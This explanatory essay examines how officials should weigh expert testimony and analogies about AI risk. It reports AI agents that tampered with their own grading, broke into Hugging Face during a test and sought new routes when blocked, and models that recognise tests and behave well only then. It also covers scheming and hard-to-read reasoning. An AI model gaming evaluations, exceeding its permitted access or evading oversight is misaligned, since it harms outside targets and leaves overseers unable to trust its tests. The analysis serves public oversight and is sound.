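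### Tests that a model may recognise

In a laboratory test, researchers can put a model in the same situation many times and change one detail to see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real incident. Hobbhahn's group uses such tests to study scheming, in which a model knowingly deceives people to pursue its own goals while hiding its intentions and abilities. Hobbhahn wrote in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that this concern had once been confined to thought experiments.

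Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in February that it had become more common for models to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before a model's release. Kokotajlo (2026) goes further in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He predicts that behaviour in evaluations will soon provide "almost no evidence" about how a model will behave in new situations.

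That is probably too strong, because it overlooks the difference between passing and failing. The strength of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time, and a dangerous one passes 90% of the time because it usually notices the test and behaves well. A pass is then only 1.1 times as likely from the safe model as from the dangerous one, so it should provide little reassurance. But the dangerous model fails 10% of the time and the safe one 1%, so a failure is ten times as likely from the dangerous model. As models get better at spotting tests, officials should trust good results less and continue to take bad ones seriously.

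Kokotajlo's own example shows how misleading a passing score can be. He told the senators that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently earned reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations. Gioino (2026) reported in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that Kokotajlo repeated this in New York five days later and added that OpenAI had taken days to find out what the agents were doing. Kokotajlo didn't identify the evaluations, and his "apparently" indicated that he had the information second-hand. A committee could ask OpenAI for the scores.

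Results from tests of ability are often easier to check than results from tests of intention. A model can cheat on either, as the July agents did when they tampered with their own grading, but researchers can time code or recheck a proof themselves. Hobbhahn cited a task in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. He also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The 26% figure is harder to interpret than the other two results because it depends on what Anthropic counts as leading research.

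These figures are strong evidence that AI is becoming more capable very quickly. Hobbhahn used them to argue that capabilities are outpacing alignment. To assess that claim, a senator would also need to know how fast alignment is improving, and there is no accepted measure of that. Hobbhahn may well be right, but his view of alignment progress rests on the judgement of researchers in the field.

In one exchange, a vivid answer went beyond the evidence. Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He said researchers studying one OpenAI model the previous year had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people couldn't fully understand. But METR relied largely on reading the July agents' reasoning to work out why they attacked Hugging Face. People had therefore begun to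 lose the ability to interpret the reasoning of at least one model, but the loss was far from complete. A complete loss would be serious, because investigators could then establish what agents did but not why.

### Asking companies for a number

At the New York hearing on 5 October, Julie Menin asked each of the four AI companies to quantify the worst-case risk from AI. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said, "I don't know," and added that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council as local governments take* (2026). Dwyer repeated that the commitment to safety mattered, not the percentage. According to Ya Libnan, Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk and called the answers "troubling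 at best".

Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged. No one knows how to measure the chance of an event that has never happened and would depend on systems that don't exist yet, so "I don't know" was accurate. If even a 1% risk is too high, OpenAI also doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1% or 20% to decide to hold back a model. But to go ahead with one, it would need reasons to believe the risk is well below 1%. Menin could have asked what reasons OpenAI had for believing this about the model it was training that week.

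The number does matter to officials, who have to compare the danger with the cost of preventing it. Menin came closer to this comparison when she asked about Sam Altman's remark, published the day before, that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. According to Dugan, Dwyer replied that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to benefit from the technology. Neither Altman nor Dwyer gave the Council a way to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

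Jacob Coxon told the same hearing that loss of control was "more likely than not". He sounded better informed than Dwyer, but he was giving a personal judgement, not a measurement. A company's refusal to give a figure is hardly evidence of how high the risk is, because its lawyers would advise against giving one either way.

The experts' estimates that reached officials that autumn also referred to different events. Coxon's was about losing control if companies carried on as they were, and it had no date. Alex Turner put the chance of AI taking over at one in three, and Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Kokotajlo's 50% was about automated research, which he believes would lead to a catastrophe but is not one in itself. All four estimates could be right at once, so an official who averaged them, or who thought that Coxon and Hubinger disagreed,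 would misunderstand them.

Kokotajlo's forecast is the most useful of these for an official deciding whom to trust, because it has a date and people can check it fairly soon. Hobbhahn's estimate that laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years has the same advantage. A correct forecast about automation wouldn't prove either of them right about catastrophe, but a badly wrong one would be a reason to doubt what they say about the pace of progress.

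### How far experts disagree

A committee that hears one expert doesn't learn how typical that expert's views are, but surveys can help. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It was run in autumn 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

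The wording also affected the answers, which is a reason to doubt them as measurements. When the question specified that the disaster would result from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. That is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two versions, but the researchers had assigned them at random. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

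Skilled forecasters have given much lower figures than AI specialists. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events, tried to persuade each other. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

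*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion to examine why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed at about 0.1%. Each side came to understand the other's reasons fairly well without adopting them. Many of the sceptics expected powerful AI to take much longer to arrive.

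Events have since favoured the worried group on that point. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the AI specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It happened in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Officials should therefore be wary of using the low estimates of catastrophe from 2022 and 2023 as they stand, and many experts have probably changed their minds since. This doesn't show that the higher estimates are right, since someone who correctly predicts the speed of progress can still be wrong about where it leads.

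Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. This is one of the main arguments for expecting loss of control. A committee that calls an excellent machine learning researcher may therefore hear from someone who has never considered the question it most wants answered. The sample was small, though, and people who know the argument may still reject it.

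Estimates vary so widely that an official can find a qualified expert to support almost any view. Donald Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, according to The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*. The median answer in the largest survey was 5%, though plenty of researchers think extinction is unlikely and a sizeable minority put the chance at zero. The gap between 0.4% and 20% matters less than it seems for a disaster of this size, because governments spend a great deal to prevent much smaller disasters that are no more probable.

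### Reports that summarise the research

Officials can avoid relying on a single expert by asking a large group to agree on a summary. Bengio and colleagues did this in the second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. Companies, campaign groups and outside specialists reviewed drafts, but the writers made the final decisions. They made no policy recommendations, which helped make the report useful to governments that disagree about regulation.

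The report's best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". AI is changing quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Officials can use a summary like this to see which claims have broad support and where the evidence is thin, which makes it harder for a single eloquent witness to pass off a personal theory as the settled view.

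But a summary goes out of date. In February Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. In September Painter spoke of tasks that take experts days. Painter may have been using a looser standard of success, so the gap between the two statements isn't a precise measure of progress. Still, a senator who had relied on the February report would have gone into the hearing greatly underestimating what agents could do. The report also couldn't cover the break-in, which happened five months later. Bengio, who chairs the report, had told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". He meant signs of deception and cheating that researchers had mostly seen in tests.

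The UN panel's brief, published exactly two months after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, shows that scientists can summarise quickly when the subject is narrow. The panel separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. Officials often find such uncertainty reassuring, when it is a reason to look for more evidence.

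### Experiments on politicians

The hearings can't show whether any of this evidence changed a politician's mind, because nobody can observe the same senator with and without the testimony. A few researchers have run experiments on officials that come closer to showing this, but none of the experiments involved an emergency.

Experts first have to get an official's attention, and facts have no particular advantage in doing that. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others were plain messages for comparison. The researchers measured whether the legislators' offices opened links to further material or signed up for an online seminar. Stories and expert information both increased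 interest, and stories worked about as well as expertise, even on such a technical subject. This fits well with the events of September, when one man's resignation moved Congress more than METR's transcripts had. But clicking a link takes little effort, so the experiment is good evidence of how AI gets a legislator's attention and little evidence of how that legislator would vote on a moratorium.

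In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer studied a somewhat higher-stakes decision, whether to cosponsor a bill. He randomly assigned which legislators in one state legislature received briefings on particular bills, and found that the briefings affected what they supported in public. *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019) found that the effect could spread to colleagues who had not been briefed. This is encouraging for organisers of sessions like Bernie Sanders's, which few Republicans attended. However, most of the bills were routine and attracted little attention. A briefing would probably matter less on a subject where the president and party leaders have already taken sides.

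Officials can also change their beliefs without noticing how good the evidence is. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with policymakers, aid workers and researchers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. They asked participants how well they expected a development programme to work, showed them evaluation results, and asked again. Participants paid too little attention to how precise the results were, and changed their minds more when the results were better than expected than when they were worse.

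If officials treat AI the same way, they will give a striking result from three incidents nearly as much weight as one from 300, and will respond more readily to reassurance than to warnings. The first seems likely, since people have even less time to study margins of error in an emergency. The second is more doubtful, because good news in the workshops meant that a programme the participants cared about was working, whereas a legislator who has built a reputation on warning about AI might welcome alarming evidence.

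*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), by Baekgaard, Christensen, Dahlmann and colleagues, gives the strongest reason for pessimism. They showed 954 Danish politicians figures on, for example, how satisfied people were with two schools, and asked which was doing better. The figures had a clear answer, but when the researchers labelled one school public and the other private, politicians who disliked the answer misread the figures more often. The researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this bias. It made prior attitudes matter more, perhaps because a longer list gives readers more chances to find something that fits their views.

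The Danish politicians had probably held views on public and private schools for decades. Few senators had a settled view in September about whether AI agents conceal their actions, so they may have been more open to evidence about it. But regulation and competition with China are old arguments, and the Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee mostly took the testimony as a reason to keep innovating, while the Democrats took it as a reason for mandatory standards. Baekgaard and colleagues would predict this split, but it doesn't prove them right, since senators can agree on the facts and want different things, and Hawley himself broke with his party.

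*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs after seeing the findings. In a separate experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were later 10 percentage points more likely to be using such letters.

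A reminder letter is cheap, makes money for the town and faces hardly any lobbying, none of which is true of halting a product worth billions. Hjort and colleagues' result applies much better to a measure like changing default passwords, which stopped an AI-assisted attack on the utility in Monterrey. An official who hears about that can have every water utility in the state do the same by the end of the month. Emergency sessions may do more good through small steps like this than through the large ones that dominate the debate.

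### Three witnesses or one

Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model is about to cause a disaster. A witness then testifies that it is. The official judges this testimony five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 5. These figures are invented.

The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 5 gives odds of 5 to 99, which is a probability of 5/104, or about 4.8%. If two more witnesses say the same, and each reached that conclusion separately, the official multiplies by 5 twice more. The odds become 125 to 99, a probability of about 56%. But if the other two are only repeating what they heard from the first, they would say the same thing whether it was true or not, so their testimony adds nothing and the probability stays at about 4.8%.

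The official now has to decide whether to act. A simple rule is to act if the expected reduction in harm exceeds the cost of the measure. The expected reduction is the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the size of the harm and by the share of it that the measure would prevent. Suppose the harm is 1,000 and the cost is 10, measured in the same unit, and the share is 0.1.

| Testimony | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of disaster | Expected harm prevented | Act at a cost of 10? |
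|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 | No |
| One witness | 5 | 4.8% | 4.8 | No |
| Three witnesses with one source | 5 | 4.8% | 4.8 | No |
| Two independent witnesses | 25 | 20.2% | 20.2 | Yes |
| Three independent witnesses | 125 | 55.8% | 55.8 | Yes |

In both cases the official hears the same words from three people, and whether to act depends entirely on how those people learned what they are reporting. With these numbers, acting is worthwhile once the probability passes 10%, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of 11. One witness provides a factor of 5, so the other two must together provide a further factor of 2.2, which they can do without being completely independent.

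Expert witnesses on AI often share sources and affiliations. Painter and Kokotajlo relied largely on METR's investigation when they told the Senate about the break-in. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, presumably drew on it for much of what she told senators at Sanders's briefing. Two other researchers, Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic, warned the public in September and have since joined METR. The summaries also involve some of the same people. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's scientific panel. Hobbhahn is also on the EU panel and informally reviewed the international report, which one of his colleagues at Apollo Research helped to write.

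A legislator who hears from METR, reads the UN brief and then consults the EU panel has not heard three independent opinions. That doesn't make the opinions wrong, and the field is small enough that the people who know most are bound to meet on committees. Testimony from Hugging Face would be more useful, because the company detected the intrusion itself and has its own logs, but none of the five Senate witnesses came from there. If those logs matched OpenAI's, a mistake or omission by OpenAI would be a much less likely explanation for what METR found.

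The way a chair picks witnesses also affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If a chair searches a hundred experts for three who will warn of disaster, their agreement is weak evidence even if they have never met, because the chair could have found them whether or not the danger was real. LaCasse reported that Hawley's witnesses mostly agreed that developers would lose the ability to control frontier systems. Any agreement would have been stronger evidence if the panel had included a sceptic.

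The rule also explains how two officials can believe the same witnesses and still disagree. When Ernst said that China would not pause if America did, she meant that an American pause would prevent only a small share of the harm, not that a disaster was unlikely. If that share is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the measure would be worth only 10 even if a disaster were certain. That is exactly what it costs, so no testimony about the danger, including more evidence about rogue agents, could justify it. To persuade Ernst, an expert would have to show that a pause could work without China or that China might agree to one.

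Officials should accept a lower threshold for a measure they can undo. Suppose that, instead of imposing a permanent restriction at a cost of 10, the official could suspend the model for three months at a cost of 2, and that this would prevent half as much of the harm, a share of 0.05. The suspension is worthwhile at any probability above 4%, so a single witness is enough to justify it, though not the permanent restriction. During the three months, the official can also find out whether the other witnesses are independent, then lift the measure or make it permanent. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that decision-makers should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step when they expect better information.

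Their argument applies both to a disaster that can't be undone and to a badly designed law that Congress would find hard to repeal. It gives less support to a suspension that is officially temporary but could last much longer. Officials may keep extending one because they don't want to be blamed if something goes wrong after they lift it, and a small company may not survive three months without its main product. The delay also does little good if the danger comes from models that won't exist for another two years, or if nobody uses the time to collect the logs.

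## How analogies shape what is judged dangerous

Officials who can't estimate the probability of a danger can still ask what it resembles. Witnesses and politicians compared AI with nuclear reactors, aircraft, weapons and photo-sharing apps, usually with a remedy in mind. For example, aircraft must be certified before they carry passengers, but nobody expects photo-sharing apps to be certified before people use them.

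### How an analogy works

In an analogy, a person reasons from a familiar thing, the source case, to a new one, the target case. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that people carry over the relations between things and leave behind most of the things' own features. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system infers that lighter objects revolve around a heavy centre that attracts them, but not that the nucleus is hot and yellow like the sun. Gentner also argued that people prefer relations that fit together, especially as cause and effect, to isolated ones. This helps explain why an analogy so often leads to a remedy. Once people have matched the causes of two problems, they expect whatever worked on the first to work on the second.

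Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, challenged an analogy made by the computer scientist Stuart Russell at a hearing in July 2023, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senators were asking how to label fake videos of politicians. Russell recalled that credit card companies hid their charges in 14 pages of tiny print until Congress made them show the main ones in large type. Klobuchar objected that a credit card was hardly comparable to a false report of a nuclear explosion. Russell replied that he only meant the law could demand much clearer labels, such as a big red frame around a machine-made image.

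Klobuchar had objected to the size of the harm, but Russell never meant his analogy to cover that. The analogy has a worse problem, which is that regulators can punish a card company because it is a known business, whereas someone faking a nuclear explosion will leave off the red frame.

Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how American officials used analogies in deciding to fight in Vietnam in 1965. According to a Rockefeller Foundation essay on AI metaphors, they disagreed over whether Vietnam was more like Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, or Korea, where American troops had helped to save the South. Khong argued that officials use an analogy for six diagnostic tasks: defining the situation, judging the stakes, finding a response, predicting whether it will succeed, deciding whether it is morally right and spotting its dangers.

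Speaker Mike Johnson's argument about a race with China covers nearly all six. It defines the situation as a contest in which every American's safety is at stake, and the response is to keep going. Under this argument, slowing down would fail because China wouldn't slow down, and it would be wrong and dangerous because it would leave Americans exposed. A person who accepts the word "race" accepts much of this before hearing any evidence about AI.

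### A "little Chernobyl"

After meeting lawmakers in Washington in September, Geoffrey Hinton compared the break-in at Hugging Face to a "little Chernobyl", according to Mint. In April 1986, staff at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine had switched off several of a reactor's safety systems and were running a safety test on it. The reactor surged out of control and exploded, spreading radioactive material across much of Europe. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year.

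Some parts of the Chernobyl analogy fit surprisingly well. As at Chernobyl, OpenAI had loosened safeguards for a test that ended up harming outsiders. Soviet specialists had known of a flaw in the reactor's control rods but had not made sure that the operators understood it, and OpenAI's leaders likewise failed to grasp what one of their teams had noticed in May. A Swedish power station detected the radiation before Moscow admitted to an accident, much as Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

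The early explanations also went wrong in similar ways. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency at first mostly blamed Chernobyl's operators, and shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design only in 1992. METR took about five weeks to correct OpenAI's account of why the agents had attacked.

Nobody died at Hugging Face, which is an obvious mismatch, though Hinton's "little" allows for it. A more important mismatch is that a reactor doesn't look for another way to release steam when engineers close one, whereas OpenAI's agents shared what they had learned and tried new routes. An official who thinks only of reactors may therefore underestimate how hard it is to contain agents. That official may also overestimate how long the damage lasts, since a company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but nobody can clean up contaminated soil that quickly.

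Hinton's phrase could support very different policies. Mint reported it alongside the "kill switch" bill and Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI development. The responses to Chernobyl don't settle which policy is better. Italy closed its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987. The Soviet Union modified its remaining Chernobyl-type reactors and kept using them. The last reactor at Chernobyl ran until 2000.

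The accident is a better guide to narrower measures. Within five months, governments agreed on a treaty that requires countries to notify each other quickly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. A similar duty would do less for AI unless developers also had to monitor their agents. OpenAI, unlike the Soviet officials, didn't know at first that it had anything to report.

Supporters of kill switches can also learn from Chernobyl, where the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button but the flaw in the control rods made the reactor's power rise at first instead of falling. Developers would need to test a kill switch under the conditions in which they might use it, including when agents have already taken over some of the company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

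Hinton could have chosen the Morris worm as his analogy instead of Chernobyl. In 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled thousands of them, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency funded a team to coordinate the response to such attacks. An official who has the worm in mind will probably want faster repairs and better sharing of information, while one who has Chernobyl in mind will want inspectors. The worm better matches how the agents got into Hugging Face, but Chernobyl better matches how a large organisation let a risky test get out of control.

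### Five comparisons and their remedies

| Comparison | Danger people notice | Danger they may miss | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A rare accident that harms people far away | Copies of a model that can run almost anywhere | A licensing agency with inspectors on site |
| Medicines approval | Side effects that appear after wide use | A model that behaves better when it recognises a test | Trials and approval before sale |
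| Aviation | Design faults that kill | Faults that nobody knows how to test for | Certification, crash investigation and grounding |
| Arms race with China | A rival getting ahead | Losing control of one's own systems | Defence spending, export controls and few limits at home |
| Consumer software | Bugs, scams and loss of privacy | Harm that an update can't undo | Updates, lawsuits and existing law |

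On 9 September Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and airplanes, according to Hindustan Times. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses fewer than 100 large power reactors and keeps its own inspectors at every plant, while the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft designs and leaves much of the checking to the manufacturers' employees. Investigators sharply criticised that delegation after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI agency would be tempted to delegate checks too, because AI companies employ so many of the people who understand the models.

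In one respect AI companies look more like nuclear operators than aircraft makers, since only a few of them train frontier models and they need enormous data centres to do it. But a thief can copy a finished model, which isn't possible with a reactor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that many uses of the nuclear comparison don't depend on close similarity, and that people can learn even from a poor fit. For example, nuclear inspectors track uranium. An official looking for AI's equivalent will find that models are too easy to copy for inspectors to track, but that they can count advanced chips, which are physical objects.

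Politicians also use nuclear history without claiming that AI resembles a reactor or a bomb. At the 2023 hearing, Richard Blumenthal quoted the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", to show that experts can underestimate a technology. He then cited the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that the government knows "how to do big things" and could bring AI under control.

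Two witnesses at that hearing drew different lessons from aviation. Dario Amodei said that AI models would soon resemble cars or airplanes, which are very useful but can kill if they are designed badly, so new models should have to pass safety tests before release. Russell wanted mathematical analysis to predict an AI's behavior as reliably as it predicts an airplane autopilot's. That standard is much harder to meet, because a model can pass every test its examiners think of and still do something unexpected. Amodei admitted that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", which seriously weakens his comparison, since aircraft inspectors can rely on decades of knowledge about how wings and engines fail.

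Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's to the same subcommittee in May 2023. American drug companies need clearance before they first try a new drug on people, as well as approval before they sell it. An official who took the comparison seriously would therefore ask AI developers to get permission for their most dangerous tests as well as for release. People usually take the comparison to mean only approval before sale, which would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's agents attacked during a test. The comparison also has a limit, because an AI model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better until the test is over, which a drug can't do.

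At the New York hearing, Julie Menin asked how to balance the race with China against the dangers of frontier models. According to Ya Libnan, Alex Turner accepted that the country had an adversary but disputed which one. He said there was a "reasonably high chance" that Americans were racing to build their own adversary, misaligned AI, which would be everyone's enemy and might one day be more powerful than China.

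In Gentner's terms, Turner kept the relation between rivals but moved AI from the role of weapon to that of enemy. This turns the argument for building AI first into an argument against it, since nobody wants to build their own enemy. The reversal is clever, but it depends on how likely misalignment is. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI takeover is one in a thousand, not Turner's one in three, can reasonably keep worrying about China. A Chinese company could also still build the same dangerous system, although a common enemy would give the two countries a reason to cooperate. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, had already called for urgent talks with China on safeguards and testing.

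Jacob Coxon told the same hearing that the companies move fast, break things and fix them later, which "works for a photo sharing app" but not for the most powerful technology ever built, according to Izaguirre. The maker of a photo app can usually correct a mistake in the next update, but Coxon's point was that a loss of control of AI might leave nobody able to issue one. He wanted to slow down the development of frontier models, and thought kill switches might help in the short term but would probably not be enough, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

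Coxon judged photo apps less harshly than many senators had judged social media. In 2023 Blumenthal, Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn all cited social media as an example of what happens when Congress waits too long. Blumenthal and Hawley also applied a specific remedy from the social media debate to AI. They had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

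Google's representative in New York, Alice Friend, treated AI more like an ordinary tool, saying that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". This is more reassuring about a fraudster who uses a chatbot than about agents that break into a company on their own, because of the difficulty with intent that Paul Ohm described to the Senate. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes an "analogy trap" in which policymakers keep switching between treating AI as a tool under product liability law, as infrastructure that needs safety rules, and as a platform like a social network.

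### When a comparison becomes law

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, AI law researcher Matthijs Maas collects 55 ways of describing AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "the new electricity". He argues that such descriptions influence which technologies people build, which effects researchers study, which problems reach officials, how officials frame them, and how legislators and courts respond.

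An early choice of words can have lasting effects. For over a decade the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict like land or sea. According to Maas, this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of a separate Cyber Command. A court may extend some of Section 230's protection to a chatbot's maker if it treats the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but may hold the company responsible for every false statement if it treats the chatbot as an author.

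Maas also warns that officials who regulate AI as a product may fail to address risks that arise during development. The break-in three years later was a risk of this kind. He doubts that officials can avoid analogies, and he doesn't conclude that they should or that any one analogy is best. His cases show that certain institutions were created after lawyers and officials used certain words. They are weaker evidence that the words led to the institutions, because the Pentagon might have wanted a Cyber Command whatever anyone called the internet.

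### Experiments on metaphors

Experiments can isolate the effect of a metaphor. The best-known are reported in *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), in which 485 students read a short report on crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it, with identical crime figures. When asked what the city should do, 74% of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, while most cited the crime figures.

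In a second experiment, changing a single word was enough to produce a difference, with shares of 71% and 54%. In later experiments, people chose which aspect of the problem to investigate further. The metaphor affected their choice when it opened the report but not when it came at the end. If hearings work the same way, a comparison in the chair's opening remarks could matter more than one in the last witness's testimony. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the effect persisted when people picked from a list of policies instead of thinking of their own.

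Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". They found no effect of the metaphor, even in the last experiment, with more than 1,000 participants. In the two experiments that measured opinions beforehand, people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whatever the wording, and their earlier attitudes explained which policy they chose.

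Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one answer had changed. People used to see neighbourhood watch schemes as enforcement but by 2014 saw them as closer to social reform. When the researchers reclassified that answer, a small effect appeared in their own new data and in those of Steen and colleagues. Under the old classification, the combined data had pointed the opposite way, so the result depends heavily on how that one answer is classified.

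Their better test left out neighbourhood watches and asked 521 people to choose between police patrols and school reform. In the "beast" group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the "virus" group. That gap of about 8 percentage points was much smaller than the 22-point gap between Republicans and Democrats, although the same researchers had reported in 2011 that a metaphor could matter more than party. Together, the experiments suggest that a metaphor has at most a small effect on a subject people already have opinions about. Steen and colleagues thought metaphors might matter more when people need them to understand the subject. Many officials were in that position when they first heard about swarms of AI agents.

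In a newer experiment on AI itself, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 Americans who had read several pages about AI. Some versions described AI in human terms, for example by saying that models "think", and others described the same systems in mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to people's views on most questions, including whether humans might lose control of AI.

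A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, including a warning that its capabilities may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The change in views about society is well supported because the researchers asked the same question before and after, but the drop in confidence is less certain because the questions about testing were different the second time. The results on loss of control were inconclusive. The articles also contained many other arguments, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the nuclear comparison. It does suggest that readers respond more to the content of a warning than to whether the writer describes AI as a person.

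### Do officials choose analogies that suit them?

Politicians in 2026 seem mostly to have chosen comparisons that fit views they already held. Hawley, for example, concluded in 2023 from the failure to regulate social media that Americans needed the right to sue AI companies. The break-in at Hugging Face was a new kind of event, but his bill in response was another way to hold the companies accountable.

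Officials also make comparisons that no expert has suggested. In New York, Jumaane Williams cited J. Marion Sims, a 19th-century surgeon who developed his techniques by operating on enslaved women, as a warning about harm done in the name of progress, according to NYC Public Advocate. Three weeks earlier, Williams had published a report calling for limits on AI, so the comparison can't have been what convinced him. But it brings to mind more readily than reactors or aircraft do that the people who bear the risks may never have agreed to them.

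Khong gives the best reason to think that analogies influence decisions. Officials compared Vietnam with Korea in private, when they had no audience to win over, as well as in public. He argued that the comparison helped to explain both why and how they fought. China had entered the Korean War when American troops came close to its border, so officials preferred gradual pressure to a heavier attack. A comparison could similarly influence an official who already wants to act on AI but hasn't decided between a licence, a lawsuit and a shutdown rule, though it is much less likely to persuade someone who opposes all three.

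### Testing an analogy

An official can start by restating the comparison without the famous name. For example, "little Chernobyl" becomes "a company ran a risky test with weak safeguards and harmed an outsider", which keeps the useful part of the comparison and leaves out the image of a burning reactor. If a proposal sounds much less urgent in those words, its supporters were relying on the name to make it seem urgent.

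Inspection worked in the nuclear case partly because inspectors can measure radiation and know roughly what dose is dangerous. An inspector at an AI company has no such instrument for misalignment and would have to rely on logs, interviews and tests that the model may recognise as tests. This is a reason to expect less from AI inspectors at first, though not a reason to keep them out.

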